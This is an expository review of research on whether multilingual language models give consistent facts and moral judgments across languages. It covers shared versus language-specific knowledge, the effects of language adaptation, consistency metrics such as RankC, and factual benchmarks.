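# Do language models give the same facts and moral judgments in every language? What the answers show about a shared conceptual core

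## What a shared conceptual core is, and what answers in several languages can show about it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Most of the big ones work in dozens of languages, so a user can ask one model the same question in English, Chinese or Hindi and compare the answers. The answers sometimes differ. Researchers want to know what this reveals about the inside of the model, particularly whether it has a *shared conceptual core*, a single store of facts, concepts or values that it uses in every language. *Cross-lingual consistency* is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers across languages, whether or not those answers are right.

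*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that a model answers correctly in English but wrongly in another language. In its opening example, Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, names Ottawa as the capital of Canada when asked in English but answers 多伦多 (Toronto) when asked in Chinese.

A model's moral judgments can also differ between languages. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse any financial support until their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, takes a paternity test. The same model gives a verdict condemning the ultimatum when the story is in English and one siding with the parents when it is translated into Chinese. Unlike an answer about the capital of Canada, these verdicts can't be checked by looking up the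 right one.

Llama 2 is an old model and capitals are an easy kind of fact, but newer models also give different answers in different languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) covers four models from 2025, including Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and compares the distribution of answers each model gives to the same question in different languages. A score of zero means the distributions are identical. The average was about 0.13 for capitals and about 0.41 for people's occupations. Some of the occupation figure is probably noise, since a question with several acceptable answers will get varied answers even when asked repeatedly in one language.

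### How a model learns to answer, and how it learns a new language

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers have the model predict each next piece of an enormous body of text and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. The model learns facts such as the capital of Canada because they help it predict text, not because anyone enters them directly. The mix of languages in the text is often uneven. According to Wang and colleagues, English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text, compared with 31.3% for BLOOM, whose developers aimed for a more even mix.

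After pretraining comes *post-training*, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, on people's preferences between responses, or on rewards for getting something right. This stage shapes the model's tone, what it refuses, and which opinions it will express. A judgment about the paternity test could therefore come from the pretraining text or from post-training, and the two may cover quite different languages.

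To adapt an existing model to a new language, a developer can repeat either stage of training. *Continued pretraining* is more prediction training on ordinary text, often in the new language. The developer can do further post-training after it or instead of it. *Language adaptation* means any of these. The *base model* is the model the developer starts with, even if it was already trained to follow instructions, and the *derivative* is the model that results.

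The proportions of training data matter for what one should expect from a regional model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, collects the training figures for many models. Singapore's government-funded SEA-LION project adapted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to Southeast Asian languages with 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of continued pretraining. Llama 3's pretraining used more than 15 trillion tokens, so the adaptation added little more than one per cent. SEA-LION's developers then used 12.3 million instruction pairs in English and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages, so nearly three quarters of the instruction data was in English.

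Many governments are in Singapore's position. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 184 state-backed AI projects in 67 countries. Most of the model-building projects that disclose their base model started from a foreign open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 14 of the 25 projects that name their base model use Llama. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba. Countries build on foreign models mainly because few can afford to train a competitive one from scratch.

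Lu and colleagues warn that a government relying on someone else's model may give up control over how that model treats history or national identity. They are more hopeful about adaptation, which lets a government inherit a model's general capabilities while adding local knowledge and norms. Brookings' *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*, about a Latin American project built on Llama 3, is less optimistic about adaptation, because a model trained further from a base model also inherits its cultural biases. Both are expectations, and a ministry would like to know which one holds for each answer. When its national model describes a border dispute or a child's duties to elderly parents, the answer may come from its own engineers' work or from the base model. Developers of open-weight models often withhold part of their training data, so the ministry usually can't trace an answer to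 its source and has to question both the base model and the adapted one in more than one language.

### Three hypotheses about what lies underneath

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) whether there is a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" or some cross-lingual core. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues draw the same contrast for single facts in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024). A model at one extreme stores a separate copy of each fact for every language, while a model at the other stores one representation and decodes it into whichever language it needs.

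On the *one store* hypothesis, the model stores the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada once in its weights and uses it to answer both the English and Chinese questions. On the *separate stores* hypothesis, the model learned "Ottawa" from English text and 渥太华 from Chinese text as two unconnected facts, so it could easily have learned only one of them.

A third possibility is *one store with language-specific steps*. The model stores the fact once, but to answer a question in Chinese it has to get from 加拿大 to its representation of Canada, and then express the answer, Ottawa, as 渥太华. Either step can go wrong while the stored fact stays intact.

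| Hypothesis | Agreement between languages | A change made in one language | Answers after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store | High, apart from the wobble that any rewording causes | Shows up in every language | Old answers carry over into the new language; a changed answer changes everywhere |
| Separate stores | High only where the texts in each language agree | Stays in that language | The new language follows its own texts; the other languages keep their old answers |
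| One store with language-specific steps | High where the steps work, patchy where they fail | Shows up in the other languages wherever the steps work | The new language can improve or shift while the store stays the same |

"Store" is a figure of speech, since a fact in a model is a pattern spread over many weights. A model need not represent all its facts the same way. It could have one representation of each capital city across languages but separate ones for religious customs, or share facts between French and Italian but not between French and Japanese. The hypotheses therefore make better sense for a particular fact and pair of languages than for a model as a whole.

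### Why answers alone do not settle it

Agreement between languages does little to distinguish between the hypotheses. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) faced this problem in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, which tests whether a model's political opinions carry over from one language to another or exist separately in each. Agreement fits both accounts, since separate opinions may still coincide by chance or because of something in the training.

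The first gap between a model's behaviour and its internal structure is that separate stores of knowledge for each language can produce the same answers because they were learned from similar texts. French and Hindi reference works both give Ottawa as the capital of Canada, so separate French and Hindi stores would agree about it. Much of the web also consists of translations. With values, a developer may have trained the same cautious, balanced response into every major language, and the agreement would then be evidence of the developer's guidelines.

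Ifergan and colleagues get around this problem by changing the model. They alter its weights so that it answers a question falsely in one language, then ask the same question in another. In their illustration, the two languages agree on Alan Turing's birthplace and on a question about sport before the edit. Afterwards, the false birthplace appears in both languages, but the false sports answer appears only in the language that was edited. Only the birthplace shows *representation sharing*, the use of one internal representation by two languages. When they measured this at scale, they found that languages could often give the same answers while sharing few representations, especially if their scripts differed.

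A shared store can still yield different answers if retrieval or wording fails in one language. In the Canadian example, Wang and colleagues looked at the intermediate stages of Llama 2's computation on the Chinese question and found "Ottawa" there, in English, before the model answered Toronto. The failure can also happen earlier, when the model processes the question. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that consistency correlates closely with how well a model maps the names of people and places in different languages into a common space. If a model doesn't connect the Chinese name for an obscure town with the English one, it can't retrieve a fact it has stored about the town when asked in Chinese.

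A model with a shared store can still give different answers in different languages if some of the steps that produce them are language-specific. This complicates the scheme that Weeber and colleagues use, which counts different answers as evidence of separate opinions.

Moral questions leave even more room for this. A translation can make a character sound ruder. The language in which the model writes out its reasoning could also matter separately from the language of the story, so Li and colleagues also tested mixed cases, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning. Or a model could weigh the same considerations in both languages but judge more leniently in one.

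In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models moral scenarios in six languages. The verdicts differed considerably between languages, but the written reasoning, which they analysed in detail for one model, mostly drew on the same ethical frameworks, with Hindi the main exception. This is consistent with a shared core plus some differences between languages, but it doesn't prove it, because the written reasoning is also output. A model could have learned one style of justification for all languages and still reach its verdicts differently in each.

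### What adaptation can do to an answer

Adaptation is a rough, real-world version of the editing experiment. Someone has changed a model, often mainly for one language, and anyone with the weights can compare the model before and after the change. Suppose a developer adapts a model to Thai, and a researcher then asks the base model and the adapted model the same question in Thai, English and Chinese. Leaving aside mixtures, there are four possible outcomes.

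The old answer may survive the training in all three languages. If the Thai text gave the same answer or never touched the subject, as is likely for a fact like Ottawa being Canada's capital, survival would be expected under any hypothesis. Survival is more informative when the Thai text contradicts the old answer, as Thai sources might on the ownership of a temple near a disputed border. If the base model's answer then persists even in Thai, a shared store becomes a more plausible explanation, though a separate Thai store could also have held that answer and kept it through the training.

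Alternatively, only the Thai answer might change. A government might be satisfied with that, although users who switched to English would still get the foreign answer. Separate stores for each language would produce this result, but so would language-specific steps. If the base model had been getting a fact wrong in Thai, as Llama 2 did with Canada in Chinese, Thai training could correct the last step without changing the store. Post-training could also teach the model to give a different reply, or to refuse, only for Thai users.

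If answers in all three languages shift together after training in only one, the case for a shared core is much stronger. Weeber and colleagues used only English political texts to push two models to the left or right, and the models' answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian shifted along with the English ones. Commercial and national derivatives are rarely trained in just one language. With a training mix like SEA-LION's, English and Thai answers could shift together simply because the developer trained the model in both. A researcher should also check answers to some unrelated questions, in case the training has affected the model more generally.

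The remaining possibility is that answers in different languages change in unrelated ways, with Thai answers moving one way, Chinese answers another and English answers not at all. In a 2024 study cited by Weeber and colleagues, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova found signs of this. They trained models further in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian and tracked the models' cultural values in twelve languages. The values changed differently from one test language to another, and the choice of training language made little difference. We would not expect this pattern if all languages shared one store, or if each had a fully separate store, since training in one language should then leave the others unchanged. Partial sharing might produce it, but so might instability. If a slight rewording can flip an answer, almost any further training will change it too, and the pattern across languages will mean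 very little.

### Whether agreement is a good thing

For most facts, people want the same answer in every language, and a shared store provides it efficiently because the model can use what it learns in one language in all the others. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) separate questions with externally checkable answers, where differences between languages usually count as faults, from moral questions that depend on culture. They argue that people intuitively expect a model answering moral questions in a given language to draw on the moral outlook in texts written by speakers of that language. By that standard, a model that gives identical moral verdicts in every language fails to reflect its users.

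One argument against varying moral advice by language is that language is a poor guide to a person's values. People speak Spanish in both Madrid and rural Guatemala, and many people use English because the model works best in it. Two members of one family could ask about the paternity test in different languages and get opposite advice without knowing it. Li and colleagues treat consistency as a safety requirement in some settings and local adaptation as appropriate in others. They also point out that bilingual people's moral judgments can shift with the language they use, so a shift in a model need not be a defect. A government adapting a foreign model may want to keep the base model's knowledge of chemistry but replace its judgments about family duty. A shared core would help with the chemistry, but it could also carry the old judgments into the new language.

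## How agreement between languages is measured

The simplest measure of cross-lingual consistency is raw agreement, the share of questions on which a model gives equivalent answers in two languages. If a model answers 1,000 questions in English and Hindi and 700 pairs of answers match, raw agreement is 70%. That figure doesn't show in which language the model answers more accurately. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge, therefore sorts questions into four groups: right in both languages, right only in English, right only in the original language, and wrong in both. The last group still doesn't separate identical mistakes from different ones.

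Ifergan and colleagues use a conditional probability instead. Given that a model knows a fact in language A, how likely is it to know the same fact in language B? If $K_A$ is the set of facts the model gets right in language A, then

$$P(\text{knows it in } B \mid \text{knows it in } A) = \frac{|K_A \cap K_B|}{|K_A|}$$

Suppose a model knows 600 facts in English, 200 in Ukrainian and 150 in both. It then knows 75% of its Ukrainian facts in English, but only 25% of its English facts in Ukrainian. Both percentages count the same 150 facts, so the gap between them reflects how many facts the model knows in each language. Ifergan and colleagues found similar gaps in real models. A model that knew a fact in a Cyrillic-script language had roughly a 40–60% chance of knowing it in a Latin-script one, against 10–20% in the other direction. The researchers suggest that knowledge transfers more easily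 from Cyrillic to Latin, but the gap alone can't show that.

They also apply the measure within a single language, using three wordings of each fact, which gives a ceiling for the agreement to expect between languages. If a model loses a fifth of the facts when the English question is reworded, losing a fifth between English and French is no sign of a language barrier.

### RankC

These measures use only the model's final answer. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduced RankC, which compares how the model ranks a whole list of candidate answers across languages. Each question is a sentence with a gap, such as "Steve Jobs worked for ___", and has about ten candidates, in this case including Apple, Microsoft, Berlin and the BBC. The model gives every candidate a probability, and sorting by probability produces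 one ranking per language.

RankC then looks at how much the two rankings overlap at each depth. P@j is the share of candidates that the top j places of both rankings have in common. For a question with N candidates, the score is

$$\text{consist} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \cdot P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

and the RankC of two languages is the average score over all questions. The weights add up to 1 and each is about 2.7 times the next, so the top of the ranking counts most.

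One of Qi and colleagues' examples is a question about the original language of the film *The Godfather*, with three candidate answers. A model might rank them Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, but English, Italian, Russian when asked in Spanish.

| Depth | Top places, English question | Top places, Spanish question | Overlap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | English | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
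| 2 | Italian, English | English, Italian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | All three | All three | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The score is about 0.33. In Qi and colleagues' own version, the Spanish ranking is Italian, Russian, English. The top answers match, the overlaps are 1, ½ and 1, and the score is 0.88. But the film's original language is English, so a model scores higher when it is wrong in both languages (0.88) than when it gets the Spanish question right (0.33). Two identical rankings with Italian on top would score a perfect 1.

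Qi and colleagues did this deliberately to measure consistency separately from accuracy. For an earlier measure, in 2020, Jiang and colleagues divided the number of questions a model got right in both languages by the number it got right in at least one, so a language in which the model knew little would score badly almost automatically.

RankC scores are hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues call a pair of languages highly consistent at around 63%, because the first of ten candidates has a weight of 0.63, so two languages whose top answers always match must score at least that. Their minimum score is actually about 79%, since a shared top candidate also adds to the overlap at every greater depth. A question whose top answers differ can still score up to 37%. An average of 63% could therefore come from a model whose top answers match on anywhere from about two fifths to four fifths of the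 questions. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. Qi and colleagues tried two other schemes and kept this one because it made the most consistent pairs stand out most clearly in a chart.

### High agreement without sharing

A model with entirely separate stores can score well on all of these measures. For example, a model with unrelated English and Hindi stores could be tested on 1,000 facts. Half are famous, like the capital of France, and the model has a 0.95 chance of answering correctly about each one in English and the same chance in Hindi. The other half are obscure, and the chance is 0.30 in each language. For any given fact, a correct answer in English doesn't change the chance of a correct answer in Hindi.

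| Facts | Knows in English | Knows in Hindi | Knows in both | Chance of knowing in Hindi, given English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 famous | 475 | 475 | 451 | 95% |
| 500 obscure | 150 | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 625 | 496 | 79% |

The model answers 62.5% of questions correctly in each language. Of the questions it answers correctly in English, it also answers about 79% correctly in Hindi. The second figure is higher because most of the facts the model gets right in English are famous, and it gets famous facts right in Hindi too. The difference therefore doesn't show that the languages share knowledge.

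Comparing facts of similar fame removes the illusion, because within each half the conditional figure drops to plain accuracy. But it is hard to know how often a fact appeared in each language's training text. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, has this problem: when a model can recall a fact in both the local language and English, it may have transferred the fact from one language to the other, or it may have seen it in English as well.

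The same mistake in two languages can be better evidence that they share a store of facts than the same correct answer. Suppose a model answering in Hindi would name Ottawa as Canada's capital 95% of the time if Hindi had a separate store, and 99% of the time if it shared one with English. Getting Ottawa in both languages then favours sharing by only 99 to 95. But suppose the model answers the English question with Moose Jaw, a small city in Saskatchewan. It might give the same answer in Hindi one time in a thousand if the stores are separate, and perhaps nine times in ten if they are shared. If it does answer Moose Jaw in Hindi, the odds shift towards sharing by a factor of 900.

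A shared mistake suggests a shared representation only if the mistake is unusual. Naming Toronto as the capital of Canada is an easy mistake in any language, and so is giving Italian as the language of a film about an Italian-American family. Qi and colleagues describe a question to which a BLOOM model gives the same wrong answer in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, but not in Hungarian or Greek. They take this as a sign that the first three languages share a representation. That is a reasonable reading, although a mistake can also spread between languages through translated text.

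### The paraphrase baseline

A model can change its answer to a moral or political question when the question is only reworded or repeated. Researchers therefore need a *paraphrase baseline*, which is how often this happens within one language. Suppose a model changes its answers to 22 of 100 moral questions when they are translated from English into Chinese. If it also changes 18 answers when the English is reworded, most of the apparent language effect is probably ordinary inconsistency. If rewording changes only 3, the language or the translation is affecting the answers.

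In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used a single measure of how far answer distributions diverge to compare answers across paraphrases, translations, related questions on one topic, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. They also gave the paraphrases to 81 people, whose answers varied at least as much as those of the large models. They had no human baseline for translations because multilingual participants were hard to find.

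An apparent difference between languages can disappear when the questions are reworded. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 scored 2.125 points further to the economic right in Spanish than in English. When they reworded the questionnaire in each language by machine-translating it into German and back, the gap shrank to −0.031. The same model's gap between French and English fell from 4.781 to 2.594, so rewording didn't account for all of it. In English alone, four of the five models scored between 0.9 and 2.5 points further to the right on the reworded questionnaire, which makes a two-point gap between languages hard to interpret.

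*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured how much small changes in the wording of a request affect longer pieces of writing. In the study, 11 models wrote passages for, against and neutrally about 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each neutral passage was then placed on a scale between the two sides that the same model had argued in the same language. Replacing one word in the request with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral position by 0.163 units. Changing the model moved it by only 0.085, and changing the language moved it by 0.284, which is less than twice the effect of the near-synonym.

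Differences between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of the variation. These differences barely changed when Amayuelas and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' output, which suggests that the wording of the requests caused them. A single answer in each language is therefore very weak evidence about a model's position.

### Answer order, forced choice and sampling

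In multiple-choice surveys, the way the options are presented can change a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models, reversing the order of the answer options in one test and asking for an option's number instead of its text in another. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human survey data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A questionnaire that runs from "agree" to "disagree" in English and the other way in Japanese could therefore produce an apparent cultural difference that comes only from the order of the options. Keeping the order fixed doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that favours the first option regardless of the question will look consistent across languages.

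Forcing a choice can also create preferences. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers produced a ranking of countries. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time and the ranking disappeared. An indifferent model that is forced to choose might give different answers in Hindi and English arbitrarily. Adding a neutral option could instead hide real differences between languages, because a model trained to avoid taking sides may choose it in every language.

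Measured agreement also depends on how researchers get an answer from the model. In *greedy decoding*, the program always takes the most probable next piece of text. In *sampling*, it draws the next piece at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested both methods on four small models, using 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The prompts were in English, German and Czech, and asked for either a number alone or a justification followed by a number. For Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model in English, the average squared difference from Americans' answers was as follows:

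| Prompt | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Justification first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

For comparison, the figure is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. Depending on the setting, the model appears either about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, or more than twice as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians.

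Libovický recommends sampling answers and asking the model for its justification first, because this resembles ordinary use and generally brought the models closer to people's answers. The exception was EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, whose distance from people's answers roughly doubled when it was asked for a justification with sampling. He also advises drawing at least 100 samples, whereas most of the earlier studies he reviewed used between one and ten. A cross-language comparison that uses one greedy answer per question could easily be measuring the decoding method instead of agreement between languages.

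Libovický also found that a model can match people's average answers without matching how their answers correlate. People who want religion to play a larger part in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He compared the correlations between answers across a model's repeated runs with the correlations across human respondents. In the setting where Mistral's average answers were closest to those of Americans, its distance from them on this measure was 1.62, while no two national populations were more than 0.95 apart. Average answers could hide the same kind of difference between one model's answers in two languages. His models are small and no longer current, so the effects may differ in size in larger models, but the check is still necessary.

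### Translation and refusals

A bad translation can make a consistent model look inconsistent. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) gives an example from school maths problems that human translators had put into several languages. In English, a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs 60% of that. The German version applies the discount to every glass after the first. Sixteen glasses then cost $64 in English and $50 in German, and a model that answers both questions correctly gets one of them marked wrong. The scoring program also created false differences by extracting some answers incorrectly.

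Translation errors can also make a question too easy. *μ²-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can be made to forget facts in several languages, describes a Chinese question about a man's "biggest fear of death". The question was supposed to ask what he feared most, and the answer was death, so the translation gave it away. Its developers caught the error by translating the Chinese back into English. The method in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, which flags a translation when most strong models fail on it, would probably miss a mistake that helps the model. It wouldn't work for moral questions, because their answers aren't marked right or wrong.

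For those, a second, independent translation is a better check. Levy Yeyati and colleagues made a new machine translation of the Political Compass, which changed 55 of the 62 Spanish statements. Of the 13 gaps between languages that had looked robust, 12 remained, including GPT-3.5's Spanish–English gap, even though it disappeared in the rewording test. The new translations were still compared with the original English, so they couldn't reveal a quirk in the English wording.

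Refusals also distort agreement. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English but declines 30 of them in Chinese, and 63 of the remaining 70 answers match. Agreement is 90% if the researcher drops the refusals and 63% if the researcher counts them as disagreements. Models are likely to decline the more contentious questions, so dropping refusals tends to make agreement look higher than it is. Amayuelas and colleagues found 790 refusals among their roughly 74,000 passages, and the models declined to argue against a position nearly three times as often as they declined to argue for one. The researchers repeated the analysis after removing only the affected results for the model that refused, and again after removing that topic and language for all 11 models. Language still mattered more than the choice of model both times.

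### Why finding no difference does not establish equality

A test for statistical significance checks whether the observed difference between two languages would be surprising if there were no real difference. A non-significant result may mean that the languages are alike, or that the study had too few questions or too much noise to detect a difference, so it doesn't show that the languages agree or that they differ. Most comparisons between languages in *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) were non-significant, and the paper wrongly treats this as a sign of inconsistent moral reasoning.

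Levy Yeyati and colleagues' results for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 show the same difficulty, although they didn't run conventional significance tests. Instead, they recalculated each gap many times on random selections of the questionnaire's statements to see how much it depended on which statements were included. None of Qwen's gaps was clearly different from zero, but the interval for Spanish minus English on the social axis ran from −1.487 to 0.679, so a sizeable gap is still possible. With the reworded questionnaire, Qwen was clearly further left on economics (by 1.469 points) and clearly more libertarian on the social axis (by 1.256) in Spanish than in English.

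To support a claim of equality, researchers should decide in advance how small a gap is negligible, say half a point, and then show that the whole interval lies within half a point of zero. They should also look at individual questions, because opposite shifts can cancel out in the average. With the official wording, Qwen's average economic gap between Spanish and English was exactly zero, but its interval ran from −0.688 to 0.688. If the model had answered every statement identically in both languages, each random selection would have given a gap of zero, so some answers must have been further left in Spanish and others further right.

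## Factual questions put to one model in several languages

Early multilingual models often contradicted themselves even within one language. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) tested two small fill-in-the-blank models, mBERT and XLM-R, on several wordings of the same fact, such as "Albert Einstein was born in ___" and "Albert Einstein is originally from ___". In English, mBERT gave matching answers to 53% of pairs of wordings. Both models averaged only 43% across English and 45 other languages. The paper didn't compare the languages with each other, but a model that changes its answer this often within a language can't reliably match its English answers either. Matching answers could also be wrong. In Japanese, mBERT gave matching answers to 52% of pairs, partly because it kept filling in the same common word, but its answers were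 both matching and correct for only 10%.

Qi and colleagues measured consistency across languages with their RankC score. From the smallest of four BLOOM models to the largest, which is about five times the size, average accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, while average consistency rose by only about two points. They concluded that larger models are more accurate but not more consistent, although the two increases don't differ much.

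The number of word pieces two languages shared predicted consistency better than whether the languages were related. BLOOM-3b, for example, gave London as David Cameron's workplace when asked in Russian and Moscow when asked in Ukrainian. The languages are closely related, but the two versions of the question shared few word pieces. Qi and colleagues suspected that facts spread between languages mainly through shared words, without any deeper common representation.

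Later models are far larger and know many more facts in every language. On some tests, the gap between languages has also shrunk.

### A benchmark of 10,000 country facts

In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked 14 open-weight models about 800 questions in each of 13 languages, just over 10,000 in all. For each question, the models had to name the country that a city, landmark, festival, artist, athlete or politician belongs to. The answer is always one of 13 countries, each paired with a language, such as Saudi Arabia with Arabic and Kenya with Swahili.

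When asked where Rashed Al Shashai is from, several models correctly answered Saudi Arabia in Arabic but got the answer wrong in English, Hindi and Swahili. Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that models often store facts separately for each language, which is the separate-stores hypothesis.

Their three metrics all use the same two error rates. The rate $a$ covers questions in the language of the country concerned, such as an Arabic question about a Saudi artist, and $n$ covers questions in any other language. The Factual Recall Score (FRS) falls as either rate rises, and the Knowledge Transferability Score (KTS) falls as the two rates move apart:

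$$\text{FRS} = \frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a+n+1} - \frac{1}{3}\right), \qquad \text{KTS} = 2\left(\frac{1}{|a-n|+1} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The third metric, X-FaKT, is the harmonic mean of these two, an average that stays low if either score is low. All three run from 0 to 1. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Errors in the country's language | Errors in other languages | FRS | KTS | X-FaKT |
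|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.4% | 9.9% | 0.835 | 0.862 | 0.848 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.2% | 16.5% | 0.742 | 0.783 | 0.762 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6% | 25.8% | 0.649 | 0.651 | 0.650 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.0% | 45.8% | 0.463 | 0.473 | 0.468 |
| Orca-2-7B | 32.0% | 56.8% | 0.295 | 0.603 | 0.396 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.7% | 66.0% | 0.247 | 0.524 | 0.336 |

All 14 models made fewer errors in the country's own language. Among the Llama models, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points at one billion parameters to 21 at eight billion and under 8 at 70 billion, so size seems to help more here than it did in BLOOM.

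The transferability score is a poor guide to transfer, though. Orca-2-7B gets a better score than Gemma-2-2B despite making more errors in both columns, because its two error rates are closer together. A model that got every question wrong would score a perfect 1. The score also doesn't measure whether a model gets the *same* facts right in different languages, so equal error rates could come from different sets of mistakes.

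Some of the home-language advantage, the gap between the two columns, may also come from guessing rather than from facts the model can recall in only one language. A model that has no information about Rashed Al Shashai could guess a country from the language of the question, and in Arabic it would probably guess Saudi Arabia. This strategy gets every question right in the paired language and wrong in the other twelve.

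Accuracy in each language follows the amount of training text fairly closely. Averaged over the models, error rates in English, Chinese, French and Japanese were 3.8% for questions about the paired country and 29.8% for other questions. They were 26.7% and 50.5% in Hindi, Russian, Arabic and Greek, and 29.5% and 53.9% in Nepali, Ukrainian, Turkish, Swahili and Thai. Within that last group, error rates were lower in Turkish and Swahili. Both use the Latin alphabet, so many names look the same as in English, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding about shared word pieces.

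### Facts documented in only one language

A model's training data may include the country facts in several languages. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by using Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One article is about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. The researchers wrote 384 questions from such articles, translated each into the other 11 languages, and had models answer without access to the articles.

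The main score, overall success, is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly both in the article's language and in the language of the test. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 41.6% and GPT-4o 38.8%. The transfer score counts only the cases in which the model answered correctly in the article's language. Gemini scored 65% and GPT-4o 67%, so both models got about a third of these cases wrong when the question was in another language.

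Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, ran the same test on newer models. Overall success was 51.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.9% for GPT-5, but 29.0% for GPT-5 mini and 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The best score had risen by about ten points in less than a year. This rise may not reflect better transfer, because overall success also rises when a model knows more facts in the article's language.

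Goldman and colleagues saw this in seven sizes of Qwen 2.5. Overall success kept rising with model size, while the transfer score climbed quickly up to 14 billion parameters and then gained only about seven points as the models grew another fivefold. This is a milder version of what Qi and colleagues found in BLOOM, and it is hard to reconcile with the shrinking gap on the country questions. This may be because the country questions involve better-known facts, which a larger model can learn separately in each language.

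Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. Facts transferred between Indonesian and the European languages in the test about as well as they did among the European languages, even though Indonesian isn't related to them. Results for individual language pairs are less reliable. For example, Gemini 2.0 Pro's perfect score from German to Indonesian is based on at most 16 questions.

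Models sometimes answer questions more accurately in the original language than in English. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, took multiple-choice questions written in Chinese, Korean and Arabic and machine-translated them into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78% of the Korean questions correctly in Korean and 68% in English. When it was instructed to think in Korean and answer in English, the English figure rose to only 69%. Accuracy was also higher in the original language in most other cases, although two of the four main models did better on the Arabic questions in English. Some of the loss may come from the translation, because questions about local matters are easy to mistranslate.

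Spoken questions add another source of error. In *CCFQA*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models the same factual questions in text and speech across eight languages, and found that current models still struggle with them.

### Where agreement comes from

A model's training text can help explain why it gets a fact right in some languages and not others. The developers of OLMo-7B published its training text and saved copies of the model throughout pretraining. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these copies on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated how often each fact appeared in the training text by counting the documents that mention both halves of it, for example 法国 (France) and 巴黎 (Paris).

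A fact's frequency explained most of the pattern. At the end of the period studied, the logarithm of that frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance that the model recalled the fact. In Russian, the model recalled nearly every fact that appeared in more than 1,000 documents. In English, it reached about 80% accuracy after an eighth of the training steps and hardly improved after that.

Frequency predicted less well whether the model would recall an individual fact. Liu and colleagues chose a frequency cut-off for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it and none below. The predictions were right for 60% to 84% of facts, depending on the language. Even the higher figures are less impressive than they look, because in a language where a model fails on most facts, predicting failure every time would also be right most of the time.

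The model recalled some facts even though they were rare in the language of the question. There were 209 of these in Arabic and 384 in Catalan, but only 7 in English. Liu and colleagues attribute them mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts were usually common. As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong.

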